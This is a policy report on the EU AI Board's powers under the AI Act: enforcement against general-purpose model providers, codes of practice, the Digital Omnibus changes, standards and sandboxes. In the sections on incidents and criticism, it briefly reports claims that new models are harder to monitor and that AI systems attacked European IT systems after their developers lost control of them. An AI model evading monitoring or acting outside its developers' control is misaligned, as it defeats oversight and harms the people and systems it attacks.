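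Most of these tasks are advisory. The Board can issue opinions on the Commission's guidelines, on codes of practice and standards, and on whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. It can also advise on enforcing the rules on general-purpose AI models. Its coordinating tasks include sharing expertise among member states and bringing national practices closer together. It can also support joint inspections, but only if the market surveillance authorities concerned agree.

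The decisions the Board takes alone mostly concern its own rules, its sub-groups and the wording of its opinions. Until July 2026 it also shared with the AI Office one decision that mattered to companies, the assessment of codes of practice. The Digital Omnibus on AI gave that decision to the Commission.

### From an alert to a fine

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, which it does through the AI Office. Companies that provide such models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, as reported in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

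Suppose the Scientific Panel suspects that a widely used model can carry out cyberattacks with little human help. The table shows the steps from the Panel's warning to a fine.

| Step | Who acts | The Board's part |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | Scientific Panel | None in sending it, but the Board may give the Commission an opinion on it |
| Decision to use enforcement powers after the alert (Article 90) | Commission | The Commission must inform the Board first |
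| Request for documents and information (Article 91) | Commission | The AI Office must inform the Board |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints | The AI Office must consult the Board first |
| Request to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | Commission | The AI Office must inform the Board |
| Decision making the company's own commitments binding (Article 93) | Commission | The AI Office must inform the Board |
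| Fine (Article 101) | Commission | None in the decision; the Commission tells the Board about the fine "as appropriate" |

The Board has most influence just before an evaluation of a general-purpose AI model, when the AI Office must consult it. An evaluation is a serious step for a company because the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. The AI Office can go ahead even if most member states object. The Act sets no deadline for the Board's answer. Waiting for one of the Board's four meetings a year could take months, so in an urgent case the AI Office would probably consult by written procedure or call an online meeting.

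After the evaluation, the Commission acts without asking the Board. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, does not mention the Board. The duty to inform the Board comes from Article 90. If the company ignores a request under Article 93, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

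The duty to inform the Board may also have a gap. *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, another online copy of the Act, says the AI Office must tell the Board of "any measure" under Articles 91 to 94. But that sentence directly follows the rule on what happens after an alert, so on a narrow reading the Commission could open a case without an alert and request information without telling the Board. The duty to consult the Board before an evaluation applies with or without an alert.

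The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not amend Article 66, Articles 88 to 93 or Article 101, so the Board's role in a case against the provider of a general-purpose AI model is the same as in the original Act.

The Omnibus did change who supervises many AI systems (products such as chatbots, not the models inside them). It makes the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. These powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Before the Office restricts such a system in a member state, it must notify that state's market surveillance authority. The new provisions do not require the Office to inform or consult the Board.

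A government that wants the AI Office to act may therefore do better to go through its own market surveillance authority. That authority can ask the Office to investigate a system and, unlike the Board, has a right to a reply, which must come within four months. It can also ask the Commission to use its powers over models.

### AI incidents and automated research

The Commission has begun to question companies. In autumn 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk, summarising an article by Maximilian Henning for the news service Rapporteur. Uuk mentions no qualified alert, so the Commission probably acted on its own initiative.

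The Board discussed such incidents at both of its autumn meetings. On 17 September the Commission presented its enforcement activities, the new capabilities of the most advanced models and some recent incidents. The Watcher Post reports that the discussion focused on safety and the need for better tools to assess and control the risks. On 18 November the Board again reviewed capabilities and incidents, along with the automation of AI research and development, in which AI systems do part of the work of building new ones. The AI Office had given the Advisory Forum a similar briefing two days earlier.

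As far as the accounts show, neither meeting led to a published opinion on these subjects, and the accounts don't report what individual governments argued. The Board could write an opinion on automated AI research without a request from the Commission, but so far it seems to have used these sessions mainly to hear briefings. Its members had already shown "keen interest" in working more closely on AI safety when the AI Office's safety team briefed them in March 2025, according to the Commission's minutes.

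Industrial policy also takes up much of the Board's time. In March 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, presented plans for what became the AI Continent Action Plan, a programme to expand AI in Europe. In November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, explained how he wants to get industry to use more AI. Industrial policy is within the Board's remit, but it leaves less time to discuss enforcement at a one-day meeting.

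### The code of practice on general-purpose AI

Companies that provide general-purpose AI models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The Board discussed the third draft on 24 March 2025. Members welcomed the progress and the recent changes, though they complained about short consultations. The Office offered the Board and its steering group on general-purpose AI an online briefing on 3 April. It planned another for 28 April on the guidelines on banned practices and on the definition of an AI system. The Commission had already issued those guidelines in February, so the briefing could explain them but came too late to change them.

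The experts finished the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's target date of 2 May. This left the Board about three weeks before its adequacy assessment on 1 August, which found the code good enough to show compliance. Companies' duties and Article 66 both took effect the next day, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The legal test was whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, share information with companies that build on them, respect copyright law and summarise the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, such as testing them, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents.

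The European Commission's page on the Board summarises the result in one sentence and mentions no reservations or dissenting states. The Board's assessment and a separate Commission opinion give the fuller reasoning. The complaints of March 2025 were about the process, so they don't show that any government thought the code too weak or too strict.

An adequacy assessment has limited legal effect. Companies can rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance, but the Omnibus recitals state that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission can still investigate a company that has signed. The assessment also covers only the text of the code. The Commission and the Board share the task of monitoring whether signatories keep to it.

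### The code on AI-generated content

The second code covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. It applies to companies that provide generative AI systems and to those that use them, for example to publish deepfakes.

Member states seem to have had more say in this one. They commented through the Board, and the experts used those comments in the second draft, along with written feedback from hundreds of other participants. The experts who led the working groups then presented that draft to the Board on 20 March 2026 and answered questions, according to the European Commission. This is closer to what members had asked for, though it doesn't prove that the Board's complaints a year earlier led to the change.

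The Commission's summary of the adequacy assessment of 9 July 2026 again mentions no reservations. The labelling rules took effect on 2 August, although providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output. In September the Board discussed the code again, along with the accompanying guidelines.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Parliament and the Council signed the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, the day before the second assessment. It entered into force on 27 July, so both codes were assessed under the old rules. The table compares the Board's tasks before and after the change.

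| Subject | Original Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of the code on general-purpose AI | The AI Office and the Board assess it and publish the result | The Commission does so, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Adequacy of the code on AI-generated content | The Commission can approve it by a binding act, under the procedure for the other code | The Commission assesses it, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion |
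| AI literacy | The Board may support the Commission's work | The Board must adopt recommendations with common objectives |
| Plans for monitoring high-risk systems after sale | The Commission sets a binding template | The Commission issues guidance by 2 September 2027, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion |
| Commission guidelines on applying the Act | No general duty to involve the Board | The Commission must involve the Board |
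| Regulatory sandboxes | National authorities coordinate within the Board | The AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor join them |

On paper the Board gained more than it lost, since the Commission now has to involve it in more of its work. But the loss is important. If the Board had refused in 2025 to find the code adequate, the AI Office could not have published a favourable joint assessment. The Commission could now assess a code favourably despite the Board's objections, though it would have to take the Board's opinion seriously and would presumably want to avoid an open dispute with the governments whose authorities share enforcement.

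The template for monitoring plans involves a similar trade. Under the original Act, a committee of member states would have voted on it and could have blocked it. Now the states instead give an opinion, through the Board, on guidance that companies can choose not to follow.

The only thing the Omnibus requires the Board to produce is recommendations on AI literacy, and it sets no deadline for them. In September the Commission told the Board that work on the recommendations was under way, and in November several states presented their own literacy programmes. The Commission's report on the November meeting doesn't mention the Board adopting any recommendations.

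### Medical devices and standards

The Board has endorsed one paper on medical devices and three on standards. The papers have no legal force, but they help companies and authorities that must apply several sets of rules at once.

The medical paper answers common questions about how the AI Act fits with EU law on medical devices and diagnostic tests. For instance, a manufacturer of software that reads X-rays may have to comply with both the Act and medical device law. A sub-group of the Board wrote the paper with the EU's coordination group for medical device regulators, and they plan to update it regularly.

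Standards give companies a practical way to meet the Act's general requirements for high-risk systems. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a European standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. This puts the company in a stronger position than following a code of practice would.

The first standards paper explains this process to the public and describes the work of CEN and CENELEC, the European organisations that draft the standards. The second reports on a survey in which the sub-group asked member states where they need new or clearer standards in the next 12 months. Each delegation sent one answer after consulting its authorities, industry and researchers. The third tracks relevant work in international bodies such as ISO. These are probably the three reports that the Board endorsed in March 2026.

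The papers did not prevent delays. In March 2025 several members told the Commission that the Act could not work well without standards. The standards still came late, which was one reason the Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

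### Sandboxes, penalties and national authorities

The Board has compared progress on regulatory sandboxes at least twice in 2026, in March and November. Every member state must have one in operation, alone or with other states, by 2 August 2027, a year later than the Act originally required. The AI Office may now open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises. It would then run its own sandbox and coordinate with the national ones, while also serving as the Board's secretariat.

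Penalties are a harder subject because each state sets its own within the Act's limits. When members asked for a more coordinated approach in March 2025, the AI Office agreed to prepare guidance on penalties and on the authorities and private bodies that certify high-risk systems. The Board can help states agree on how to treat similar offences, but it cannot set a common scale of fines.

It is unclear how many states have designated their market surveillance and notifying authorities. The Commission's report on the November 2026 meeting gives no number. But appointments were still on the agenda more than 15 months after the 2 August 2025 deadline, so some were probably late or incomplete.

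The Omnibus supports this reading. According to its recitals, "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities" and late standards caused problems that justified postponing the high-risk rules. Many governments on the Board, which is meant to help apply the Act, were therefore late in applying it themselves. The Board could compare their progress and offer advice, but it could not require them to appoint their authorities.

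### Criticism of enforcement

In November 2026 three AI policy and safety organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to the European Council, where EU heads of government meet. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they argued that the latest models had become dangerously capable of carrying out cyberattacks, and that AI systems had already attacked European IT systems in incidents where their developers lost control of them. They wanted the Commission to follow its questions to companies with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

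The letter's signatories also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare about themselves, for example on computing power and test results, because the strictest duties in the Act rely on those declarations. This is probably their strongest point, since an AI Office that cannot check a company's answers will struggle to decide whether an evaluation is needed.

Uuk reports no direct reply from the Commission to the letter, but the Commission's recent actions address part of the criticism. It has started asking companies questions, and the action plan on cybersecurity and AI that it presented to the Board in September includes facilities for testing what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. Virkkunen has also argued that incidents often cross borders and are likely to happen again, so the Commission is raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

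There is a reasonable case for starting with questions. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for less than four months when the letter appeared. To check whether a company complies, the AI Office may evaluate a model only if the information it has requested is insufficient, but it can move faster when investigating a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert.

Parliament and the Council partly agreed with the critics about resources. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, and its recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But it sets no budget or number of posts, and it gives the Office many more systems to supervise. The Office can recover the cost of supervising those systems from companies that break the rules, but only after it has found a violation.

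The Board can't fix most of these problems. It has no say over the budgets of the AI Office or national authorities, and it can't open an investigation or order an evaluation. It also can't change the dates in the Act, including the one that gives providers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The Board controls how quickly it responds when the AI Office consults it, and how often it gives opinions without being asked. It could regularly publish a count of the states that have designated their authorities, which would put some pressure on the late ones. It could also send the Commission an opinion on the staff and testing capacity that enforcement needs. The Commission would not have to follow it, but would find it harder to dismiss if most of the 27 governments had backed it.
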